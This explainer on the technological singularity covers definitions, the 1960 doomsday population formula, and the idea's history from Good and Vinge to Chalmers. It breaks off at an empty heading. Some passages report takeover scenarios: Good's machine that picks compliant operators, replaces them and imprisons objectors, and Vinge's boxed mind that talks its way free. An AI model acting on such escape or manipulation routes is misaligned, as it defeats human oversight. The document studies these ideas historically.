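# The technological singularity and the people who expect it to fill the universe with intelligence

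## What does "the singularity" mean?

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, outruns people's ability to predict or control it. In the usual account, people build a computer system that is better than they are at designing computer systems. That system designs a better one, and so on, until human beings no longer set the pace of invention and perhaps no longer understand it. The British statistician I. J. Good described this process in 1965, and the American novelist Vernor Vinge later popularized the name "singularity" for its outcome. By 2026 the heads of several AI companies were saying that the singularity had begun.

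Some of the best-known people who expect a singularity, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, also expect the resulting intelligence to leave Earth and turn much of the matter in the universe into matter that thinks. This is a separate claim, because machines could surpass people and stay on Earth, and a civilisation whose technology advanced slowly could in principle still settle other star systems.

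Superintelligence means an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. A chess program does not qualify, because it surpasses people only at chess. Some writers use the term speed superintelligence for a mind of roughly human quality that runs much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do a year's worth of thinking in about half a minute.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system builds or improves its successor, which does the same in turn. An engineer who writes code faster with an AI assistant has not started this process, because a person still decides what to try next and sets the pace. It starts when the AI system can do both. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology, or chip production. Software would probably come first, because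 training a new model takes much less time than building a chip factory. The definition does not specify a speed, so a system that took ten years to produce each generation would still qualify.

### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function or an equation stops giving a usable value. A simple example is 1/x, which equals 1 at x = 1, 10 at x = 0.1, and 1,000 at x = 0.001. It grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero, and at x = 0 it has no value.

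Physicists use the word in the same sense. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, gives an infinite density at the centre of a black hole. Most physicists conclude that the theory fails under such extreme conditions and that another theory, still unknown, is needed, not that the density there is literally infinite. The event horizon is a boundary that surrounds the centre at a distance, and no light or other signal from inside it can reach an observer outside.

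Writers on technology borrowed both images. The rising curve suggests that change comes faster and faster until the familiar description of human affairs no longer applies. The black hole suggests that people cannot see what lies ahead, just as an observer outside the horizon cannot see in, however slowly or quickly things happen there. Much of the confusion about the singularity comes from people using one word for both ideas.

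### Three schools of thought

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, cleared up the confusion over the word "singularity" in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a research group he had helped to found. He identified three schools of thought that used the word and called them Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. For each, he stated a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

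The core claim of the Accelerating Change school is that technology helps to produce more technology, so change speeds up. The recent past is therefore a poor guide to how much change is coming, though people tend to expect about as much in the coming decades as they have seen in their own lifetimes. In its strong form, the school holds that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive. Yudkowsky listed Kurzweil as an advocate. The school's favourite example is Moore's law, the long-standing regularity by which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years.

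Vinge's school, the Event Horizon, holds that the future will become different in kind from anything before it once something smarter than a human brain takes over the work of technical and social progress. Human brains have produced all of that progress so far. The smarter mind could be an AI or a person with a computer wired into the brain. The strong claim adds that nobody can say anything about that future, because knowing what a superhuman mind will do would require a superhuman mind, just as knowing where IBM's chess computer Deep Blue will move would require playing chess as well as Deep Blue.

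The chess example does not fully support the strong claim. A spectator who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still sensibly bet that it will beat an amateur. We may be able to predict something about the outcome without knowing how the smarter party will reach it, at least when we know its goal. The strong claim is more convincing when we don't know the goal either.

The Intelligence Explosion takes its name from Good. Intelligence produces technology, so when a technology raises intelligence, that greater intelligence can be used to improve the technology further. The argument applies to people as well as machines, since humans with brain implants would probably use their improved minds to design the next generation of implants. In the strong version, the process resembles a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement leading on average to more than one further improvement of similar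 size, until superintelligence arrives and growth meets physical limits.

Whether a chain of improvements ends on its own depends on whether each improvement triggers, on average, fewer or more than one other. If the average is 0.9, the first improvement leads to 0.9 more, those lead to 0.81 more, and so on, for a total of ten. If the average is 0.99, the total is a hundred. If it is above 1, the total has no limit, and only something outside the calculation can end the process.

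Yudkowsky's main complaint was that people mixed these ideas together. The core claims are compatible, since change can speed up, smarter minds can make the future strange, and intelligence can increase itself, all at once. But the strong claims contradict each other. Someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 assumes that extrapolation can predict the future, which is impossible under Vinge's strong Event Horizon claim. That forecast also conflicts with the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, under which progress would leave the old curve once machines did the research at the speed of transistors. And someone who describes how an intelligence explosion will unfold, up to the physical limits, is predicting more than anyone could if Vinge's strong claim were true.

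Evidence for one school therefore need not support another. Falling computer prices are relevant to Accelerating Change, but they are not evidence about whether an AI system can design a better AI system. If prices kept falling smoothly forever, that would count against an intelligence explosion.

An old FAQ of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, defined the singularity differently, as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay sets this aside because it is only a definition, with no premises and no consequences. Its one merit is that it describes growth that eventually slows, as growth in the real world usually does.

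### Exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity

In mathematics, "exponential" means growing at a constant percentage rate, though in everyday speech it means very fast. Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023) explains that a population growing by 2 percent every year is growing exponentially, because the same percentage applies to an ever larger number. A population of 3 billion growing at that rate doubles about every 35 years. After 350 years it has doubled ten times and reached roughly 3 trillion. That figure is absurd but still finite, because an exponential curve has a finite value at every date.

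An exponential curve also has no special moment, because it grows by the same percentage in every period of equal length. Popular accounts sometimes place the singularity at the bend where a graph of exponential growth seems to turn from flat to steep, but the position of that bend depends on the scale of the vertical axis.

Growth can reach infinity at a definite date only if the percentage growth rate keeps rising. For example, suppose a quantity takes 32 years to double, then 16 years to double again, then 8, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take a total of 64 years, so the quantity would reach infinity at that point. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

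One equation covers both cases. Let x be the thing that grows, and let its growth per year be

dx/dt = c · x^p

where c is a constant and the exponent p expresses how strongly the present size feeds further growth. If p equals 1, growth is exponential. If p is below 1, x keeps growing but the percentage rate falls over time. If p is above 1 by any amount at all, x reaches infinity at a finite date. The amount decides how soon. For something that starts out growing at 2 percent a year, an exponent of 2 puts the infinity 50 years away, and an exponent of 1.01 puts it 5,000 years away.

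### A forecast for 13 November 2026

The best-known example of such a curve is the formula that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted to historical world population in *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science*. It gives an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves.

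Biologists of the time usually assumed that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so the growth rate falls as their number rises, and the population levels off in an S-shaped curve. Von Foerster and his co-authors proposed that humans differ because they communicate. People who can talk to one another can form coalitions, until the whole species is in effect a single player in a game against nature. More people then means better technique and fewer deaths, and the growth rate rises with the number of people. The three wrote this as a rate proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the population and k is a number to be found from the data. Solving the equation gives

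N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t is the year, K is a constant and t₀ is the date at which the bottom of the fraction reaches zero and N becomes infinite. They called that date doomsday.

To find the constants, they fitted the formula to 24 estimates of world population going back to the time of Christ. The best fit was K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87. In the notation used above, the exponent p is about 2.01. The curve missed the historical estimates by about 7 percent on average, which is very close for a three-constant formula covering two thousand years.

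Anyone can check the formula with a calculator. In the middle of 1960, doomsday was 66.37 years away. Raising 66.37 to the power 0.99 gives 63.6, and dividing 179 billion by 63.6 gives 2.81 billion people. The World Bank's *Population, Total for World* lists the actual population as 3.02 billion, so the formula was 7 percent too low, about its usual error. In the middle of 2025, doomsday was 1.37 years away, and the same steps give 131 billion. The United Nations estimate for 2025, as reported in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), is 8.23 billion, so the formula was too high by a factor of sixteen.

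This table shows how the fit went wrong in the years between. The real figures for 1960 and 1970 come from the World Bank, those for 1987 and 2011 come from Our World in Data, and the one for 2025 is the UN estimate.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 |
| 1970 | 3.31 | 3.68 |
| 1987 | 4.72 | 5.0 |
| 2011 | 12.0 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.23 |

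For three decades after the doomsday formula's publication, the world had more people than the formula predicted. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms found that the population was still higher than predicted at the halfway point, in 1994. The historian Alan MacEachern dates the beginning of the formula's decline to around 1993.

The formula's failure appears earlier in the growth rate than in the total population. Under the formula, the yearly rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it has to keep rising. According to the World Bank's *Population Growth for World*, the real rate was 2.1 percent in 1963, well above the formula's 1.6. It then drifted down while the formula's rate rose, and the two crossed in 1975. By 2024 the real rate was 0.96 percent and the formula's was about 42 percent. The mechanism had therefore failed by the mid-1970s,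 but the failure didn't show in the total for almost twenty years because the population had grown faster than the formula predicted during the 1960s.

Population growth slowed because birth rates fell. Earlier, medicine, sanitation and better food supplies had cut death rates while birth rates stayed high, and in those conditions more people and more technology did mean faster growth. Then people began to have smaller families, and growth slowed without famine or a shortage of space. The global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, according to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. By October 2026, with about 8.3 billion people alive, demographers in dozens of countries were worrying about too few births, according to DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

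Even without that change of habits, the formula was certain from the start to fail before 2026. If nobody died, growth of 42 percent a year would still require every woman of childbearing age to have well over one baby a year. But the formula gave no way to predict when it would fail or why.

### The joke and the margin of error

The exact day was a joke, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). The value 2026.87 only narrows the date to the middle of November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The original paper gives a margin of plus or minus 5.5 years, or from spring 2021 to spring 2032.

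The forecast has already failed, even though that margin runs to 2032. With doomsday moved to the far end of the range and the other constants unchanged, the curve still gives about 27 billion people in 2025, more than three times the real number. A margin of this kind measures how far the data scatter around the chosen curve, so it is valid only if the curve has the right shape, and the shape of this curve turned out to be wrong.

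It is harder to settle how seriously von Foerster meant any of it. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, was still unsure after studying his archived papers. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, defended the article with a straight face against critical letters, and never wrote on demography again. The computer scientist Luis Rocha, who discussed the article with him, is more definite in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). He calls it tongue-in-cheek, a demonstration that past data will mislead a forecaster when the system can adapt, and a plea to act on population growth before finite resources curbed it.

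The paper's text gives Rocha some support. Von Foerster and colleagues ran their formula backwards for fun and found that the first human being, a population of one, would have lived 200 billion years ago, far longer ago than any astronomer's estimate of when the universe began. They also closed by proposing a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady, and calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate to about half. The birth rate has since roughly halved without a worldwide peoplo-stat. The population is still growing, by about 0.8 percent in 2026, and on the UN's projections it will be shrinking by 2084.

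### Reading an infinity

The formula gave an infinite population at a certain date, which meant only that it had to stop describing the world by then. In fact, it had stopped decades earlier. Similarly, a standard approximation used by engineers for the air pressure on a wing goes to infinity at the speed of sound, because it leaves out effects that become important there. Pilots have been flying through the speed of sound since 1947.

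This is a reason to doubt any date for the singularity read off a curve that goes to infinity, but the growth before that date can still be real. World population rose from 3 billion to more than 8 billion in one lifetime, and the doomsday formula predicted the rise well for half of that time.

The coalition of people in the 1960 paper and the self-improving machine in Good's argument both speed up their own growth as they grow. Believers in an intelligence explosion need to assume that this feedback lasts long enough for machines to far surpass human abilities, but not that growth becomes infinite. In Yudkowsky's strong version, it ends at physical limits. With population, something inside the loop weakened the feedback long before any physical limit came near. The growth of machine intelligence could likewise stall early, or it could leave human abilities far behind before it stops.

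## Who first had the idea, and how did it change?

No single person came up with the idea of the singularity. Long before computers existed, writers worried about machines replacing people and thought about how the growth of knowledge speeds up further growth. In the late 1950s, Good added the central idea, a machine that designs a better machine. In the 1980s, Vinge connected that idea to the word "singularity" and added the claim that nobody can predict what comes after it.

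### Before computers

The earliest candidate is the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who died in 1794, during the Revolution. In an article in *AI Magazine*, Mahendra Prasad argues that Condorcet was the first to propose an intelligence explosion and to model one mathematically. In his last book, Condorcet described a loop in which better-educated people make discoveries that improve the next generation's education. He expected human faculties themselves to improve, with no limit that anyone could name. This growth in intelligence feeds on itself, which supports Prasad's claim. But Condorcet's loop improves human intelligence one generation at a time and doesn't involve machines designing anything.

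In 1863, Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, argued in his article "Darwin among the Machines" that people were "creating our own successors" by giving machines a little more power and self-regulation every day. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early thinking about the dangers of AI, begins with this article. Butler expected human beings to become the inferior race, and he recommended destroying every machine immediately. In his account, though, people make all the improvements to the machines, and he thought the process would take ages.

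The American writer John W. Campbell came closer in his 1932 science fiction story "The Last Evolution". In it, machines that people have built design successors made of pure energy, which drive off alien invaders after humankind has died out. The story includes the whole progression from people to machines to something beyond machines, but Campbell gave no reason to expect anything like it to happen.

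### Turing and von Neumann

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, discussed the subject in two talks in 1951. In one, which Muehlhauser quotes, he thought that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes the other, in which Turing supposed that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even so, he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Turing's machines overtake people by learning, and neither passage describes them building better machines.

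John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician and another founder of computing, had already reached that point by a different route. In lectures in 1948 and 1949, he considered automata that build other automata. He argued that below a certain level of complexity, a machine can make only things simpler than itself, as a lathe does. Above that level, an automaton could produce others more complex than itself, these could do the same, and the process could become "explosive". Muehlhauser judges that von Neumann came very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. His argument differs in that it concerns complexity and reproduction, and a more complex machine is not necessarily more intelligent.

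Von Neumann is better known in this history for a remark that his friend Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician, wrote down. In a long tribute published in 1958, the year after von Neumann died, Ulam recalled a conversation between them that "centered on the ever accelerating progress of technology" and on changes "in the mode of human life". Ulam wrote that this gives "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

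People often cite this remark as the first statement of the technological singularity. It is the first known use of the word in this setting, although we have only Ulam's paraphrase and the word may be his. The remark is about the pace of technology in general and doesn't mention intelligent machines, so it is closer to Yudkowsky's Accelerating Change school than to the Intelligence Explosion school. Vinge (1993) quoted the sentence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and also noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

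### Good before 1965

Irving John Good was the son of Polish Jewish immigrants to London. He finished a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge in 1941 and went to Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, where he worked with Turing for nearly two years on German naval messages. Much of the work was statistical. The codebreakers used messages they had already read to rule out improbable settings of the German cipher machine, and concentrated on the rest. Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that the two men also played chess and Go and talked about intelligent machines. Nobody can now say how much of Good's later argument came from those conversations.

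When Good wrote about the "intelligence explosion" in 1965, he referred readers to three of his own earlier pieces. The oldest was a 1951 book review. The second was a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958, which the company printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). A perceptron was an early artificial neural network, a set of simple connected units loosely modelled on brain cells. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had recently made the name famous, but Good was not much impressed by the theory. Rosenblatt had apparently withdrawn all his theorems, and Good's list of Rosenblatt's contributions began with choosing a good name and getting a lot of publicity for it.

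Good described the explosion on the last page of the lecture. He told his audience that once a machine was capable enough, people could have it design a better one. Machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. The outcome could be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on what the machines did, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

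Good also expected the change to be abrupt, because he suspected that no mechanical brain would be much use until it was near a critical size. There would then be very little time between having no good machine and having a great many excellent ones. He welcomed the slower work of simulating intelligence on ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and let people adapt. He guessed that if a really useful artificial brain came within a century at all, it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. That gives a range from about 1972 to 1989.

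The third piece, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), describes a series of increasingly intelligent machines. Good thought the main difficulty was to build one with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would then probably produce a machine with the intelligence of a baby, and spending a small percentage more would produce one with the intelligence of a baby Newton. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then develop at an "explosive" rate, by which he meant far faster than it ever had.

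He wanted there to be only one such machine in the end, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, the two machines would presumably hold a summit conference and decide to connect themselves together. "Oracles of the world unite!" he added. He guessed the date would be 1978. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and in that case he hoped for specially bred human geniuses, but he thought there was probably no ceiling.

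### The 1965 paper

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good barely defended this claim, though he wrote a little later that such a machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely and might solve the problems "created by microbes and men" as well as those it created itself. Barrat connects this hope to the Cold War and to Good's own past, in which machines had already helped him and his colleagues against one mortal threat.

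In the famous passage two pages later, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". He concluded that it would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

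People who quote the passage often leave out that last condition, as Barrat points out, and without it Good sounds much more confident than he was. Good expected that people would have to ask the machine how to control it. But a machine that was not already docile might give a false answer, so the method works only on a machine that is fairly safe to begin with. Good thought it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made the point about the last invention.

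Good answered two objections. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no sense in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary human intelligence would be a waste of money, but thought that twice the sum would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its replacement because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment until it was unrecognisable.

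Good then tried to estimate what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good called this sum a keynes and suggested that the machine might be worth a million of them, "although the sign is uncertain", meaning that it would be either enormously valuable or enormously harmful. He doubted that anyone would put up more than a thousandth of a keynes, or £100 million, without seeing the machine first. The open questions he listed included whether the human race would become redundant, whether a machine could feel pain, and whether people should dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it was obsolete.

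All this takes up only about four of the paper's nearly sixty pages. Most of the rest is about the brain, because Good thought that designing the machine would require a better understanding of the brain, of human thought, or of both. He started from the work of the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb, who had proposed that an idea corresponds to a group of brain cells, a "cell assembly", that tend to fire together. Good added smaller groups, called subassemblies, that several assemblies share. When one assembly is active, the subassemblies it shares with others help to activate those too, so one idea leads to another. He also suggested that one purpose of sleep is to let half-formed assemblies consolidate, because the strongly active ones suppress them during the day.

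Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine, like a brain, would have to handle meanings to save space. Suppose that people can express every fact in a hundred differently worded sentences. A brain that stored sentences would need a hundred entries for each fact, and 100 × 100, or 10,000, links between sentences for every link between two facts. Storing each meaning once avoids nearly all of these entries and links.

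Good expected the first such machine to use a very large artificial neural network with many parts working at once, to be very good with language, and to learn from reward and punishment as a child does. This is a fair outline of the AI systems of the 2020s. He also thought that tiny radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons, but nobody has needed them. He considered it "more probable than not" that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century, but it did not.

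### Good's change of mind

By 1970 Good was writing more about control. In a paper that year, which Muehlhauser quotes, he called for an association to discuss the implications and safeguards, and hoped people would have thought them through by 1980. He also explained why Turing's idea of turning off the power might fail. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men with no fear for their jobs, and see that they were well paid. Later it could replace them with robots. Anyone who objected would face ridicule and then, if necessary, prison. Good concluded that people should keep an eye on the motivation of machines, "just as we should with politicians".

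He went further in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society, an engineers' association, gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. Good, who was over eighty, wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. His longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave Barrat a copy. It quoted the opening sentence of the 1965 paper and said Good now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and wrote of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings".

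The evidence that Good changed his mind is one unpublished document, known through a book by the journalist Barrat, but the words are Good's own and fit his earlier writing. Barrat calls the change a U-turn. It looks less sudden given that Good had already described extermination as one of two possible endings in his 1959 lecture. He later came to think it the more likely of the two, for reasons related to rivalry between nations, but he did not withdraw his argument for the intelligence explosion.

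### Vinge's wall across the future

Vernor Vinge came to the subject through a problem in writing fiction. One of his first published stories, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), is about a chimpanzee made much more intelligent by a link to a computer. Vinge later recalled that he had wanted to write about a human with the same advantage. John W. Campbell, who had written "The Last Evolution" and was by then an influential magazine editor, rejected the attempt, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write such a story. The difficulty is that an author has to supply a character's thoughts himself, even though he can easily invent a character who is stronger or richer than he is.

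Julius Lukasiewicz drew a general conclusion from this before Vinge did, writing in 1974 that a "merely intelligent man" could hardly hope to predict the effect of an ultraintelligent device. Vinge gave the idea its name in a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in 1983. He wrote that when people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a kind of singularity, as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". In his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few survivors in the far future find that the rest of humanity has disappeared. They never learn for certain why, but a singularity is one explanation. In the afterword, Vinge said it was very unlikely that a real singularity would make humanity vanish so cleanly.

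The essay that made the idea widely known began as a paper for a symposium in Ohio in March 1993, which a NASA research centre sponsored. Vinge told his audience that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it:

- people might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
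- a large computer network might "wake up", together with its users;
- the connection between a computer and its user might become so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent;
- biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

Good's argument required a machine that designs machines, but Vinge thought any mind above the human level would be enough, because it would speed up progress of every kind, including progress in making still better minds. He supported this with an analogy. Animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, which works through trial and error in the real world, and many animals die in the process. People can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials much faster still would be as different from people as people are from animals.

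He also described what would happen if he were wrong, perhaps because machines cannot think or because a single brain cell does far more computing than most people suppose. Improvements in computer hardware would level off in the early 2000s, because designers would be unable to automate their increasingly complicated work. Machines would be very powerful, but they would never become conscious.

Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but missed its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would not be a tool for people, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". This is a little unfair, since Good had written about extermination in 1959 and redundancy in 1965, but Vinge looked much more closely at whether people could control such a machine. He compared it to a person shut up in a house by masters who think a million times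 more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner could surely think of helpful advice for the masters that would also happen to set the prisoner free. He thought strict built-in rules would fail too, because they would make the machine less capable and competitors would prefer the unrestricted version. He expected competition to defeat laws against such machines as well, since a ban would only ensure that somebody else got them first.

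Vinge thought the outcome could be "pretty bad". The physical extinction of humanity was one possibility, and perhaps not the most frightening. He pointed to the ways people treat animals, and imagined human-level minds serving as components in larger systems, with some of these minds doing nothing but processing signals.

Vinge had hoped that the two routes through human beings, which he called intelligence amplification, would be safer. He recommended research on them, including chess tournaments for teams of people and computers. By the end he was no longer sure, because millions of years of deadly competition had shaped human nature, and a mind designed from nothing might be kinder. One reader of his draft also warned him that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". The best principle he could find for the new era was one he remembered from Good: treat your inferiors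 as you would like your superiors to treat you.

### How early readers answered

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected replies to Vinge from about a dozen scientists, philosophers and writers. They were a sympathetic group, and most accepted that minds greater than human ones were possible. They objected mainly to the speed of change Vinge expected and to his claim that we can't predict what would come after it.

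Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropians, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought a superintelligence would still need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies, so its effects would spread over years or decades. He also thought computer scientists found it easier than economists did to imagine the world being transformed overnight. Hanson doubted that smarter designers would lead to ever faster progress, because the easiest improvements come first. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford thought that most of humanity would not take part, and that those who did would have to protect themselves from everyone else.

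Vinge's claim that nobody can predict what follows the singularity held up worst. The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated it from two other claims that Vinge had run together with it, that progress becomes extremely fast and that superintelligence arrives. Those two could be true even if the future were predictable. If it were unpredictable, he added, there would be no point in trying to make the singularity go well, since nobody could know what effect any present action would have. The physicist Michael Nielsen observed that prediction requires only treating some outcomes as more likely than others, not certainty, and that the laws of physics already rule out many outcomes, however intelligent the machines are.

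Vinge had compared people facing a superior mind to goldfish facing people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly, whereas people can, and already know a good deal about how minds work. He asked Vinge to disown the phrase about things being completely unknowable, because enthusiasts were using it to scold anyone who tried to think further ahead. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, had similarly complained that an inquiry ends when someone says nobody can predict anything after the singularity, just as it does when someone says "It is the Will of God."

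Like the example of Deep Blue, these objections seriously weaken the strong version of Vinge's claim but not his core claim. The replies on speed were less conclusive, because they gave reasons to expect delays but no way to tell whether the delays would last months or decades.

### A promise and a task

The hopeful version of the idea is older than Vinge's essay. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Mind Children* in 1988, and Vinge relied on it for his estimate of how quickly computers would improve. Moravec wrote that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", and that even machines only as clever as people would have enormous advantages in any competition. He still wanted to build them. He argued that a virus, an asteroid or the swelling of the sun would eventually destroy any culture that stood still, but that a culture that grew fast enough had some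 chance of lasting forever.

The other half of his answer is in the book's title. If the machines are humanity's children, they are inheriting the world when they take over, and parents do not usually regard that as a defeat. The comparison holds only to the extent that the machines resemble their makers. Butler had also called the machines our successors, but he wanted to destroy them.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil described people merging with their machines, so that the superhuman minds of the future would be our own, greatly extended. This removed the conflict between humans and the machines they create. It was Vinge's third route, the close link between person and computer, without most of Vinge's fear. Kurzweil also gave the singularity a date and described life afterwards in some detail, although Vinge had argued that people could not foresee it.

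Yudkowsky began as the most extreme enthusiast. When he was about nineteen, he wrote in his reply to Vinge for Hanson's collection that "my first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He reasoned that a superintelligence would be better than people at working out what was right, so if it exterminated them it would have compelling grounds. He called it "a hideously bad idea" to program such a mind with arbitrary goals. His T-shirts were printed with "Singularity 2005", which he explained was a target date, not a prediction.

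Within a few years he had changed his mind about goals. He came to think that a superintelligence would not have good intentions just because it was intelligent, and that it would care about human beings only if its designers had managed to make it do so. In 1959 Good had given this problem one line, advising that the machines be given the aim of serving people. Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) had already suggested why such a simple instruction would not be enough. Its machines have orders to serve people and guard them from harm, and they carry these out by interfering in every part of life and lobotomising anyone who resists.

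Yudkowsky therefore saw the singularity as an engineering problem that somebody had to solve before the machine existed, rather than a fate to dread or a reward to wait for. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on whether humanity can survive advanced AI, describes most of the thinking before 2000 as extremely speculative, and Yudkowsky tried to make it less so. His later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, begins by quoting Good's passage from 1965 and treats what Good had thought would "unquestionably" happen as an open research question.

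## Does the argument for an intelligence explosion hold?

Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first ultraintelligent machine. His reasoning has only a few steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
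4. Those machines can design better ones in turn, and this continues.
5. Therefore machine intelligence leaves human intelligence far behind.

The first premise is true by definition, and hardly anyone disputes the second. The argument becomes doubtful at step 4, which Good took for granted. A machine might design better machines than people can but be unable to design one better than itself.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that if people build a machine that can design better machines than any person can, it can improve on its own design, because people were able to produce that design. The same reasoning applies to its successor. But this doesn't establish how large the improvements will be. Chalmers gave the example of a 10 percent increase in intelligence that leads to a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Those machines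 would keep improving forever without getting more than about 21 percent above where they started.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers wanted a version of the argument in which an opponent would have to say exactly which premise was false. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

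1. Unless a defeater gets in the way, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, with the same exception.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again with that exception.
4. Therefore, unless a defeater gets in the way, AI++ will arrive before too long.

He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban. If the word covered everything that could prevent a singularity, the conclusion would be trivially true.

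Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to copy what it does. He added that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. The second premise depends on people building the first AI by a method they can go on improving. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence, he pointed out, but doing it better does not produce cleverer children. Copying a brain neuron by neuron has the same weakness, since a more exact copy is no cleverer than the original. Designers can go on improving a learning program, though, by refining its learning method or training it for longer.

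The third premise contains Good's explosion. It rests on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its maker, the best machine it can design is at least 10 percent more intelligent than the best its maker could design. The thesis only has to hold until machines reach superintelligence. If that means a hundred times human intelligence, steps of 10 percent would reach it in 49 generations.

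Massimo Pigliucci, another philosopher, heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and complained on the website of IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, though the definitions assume that people, mice and machines can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. Chalmers accepted that some people would reject this assumption, so he also stated the argument without it. That version requires an ability, such as programming, that helps its owner build systems with more of it, and requires that other abilities people care about, such as doing science, increase along with it.

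### Where Chalmers thought it might fail

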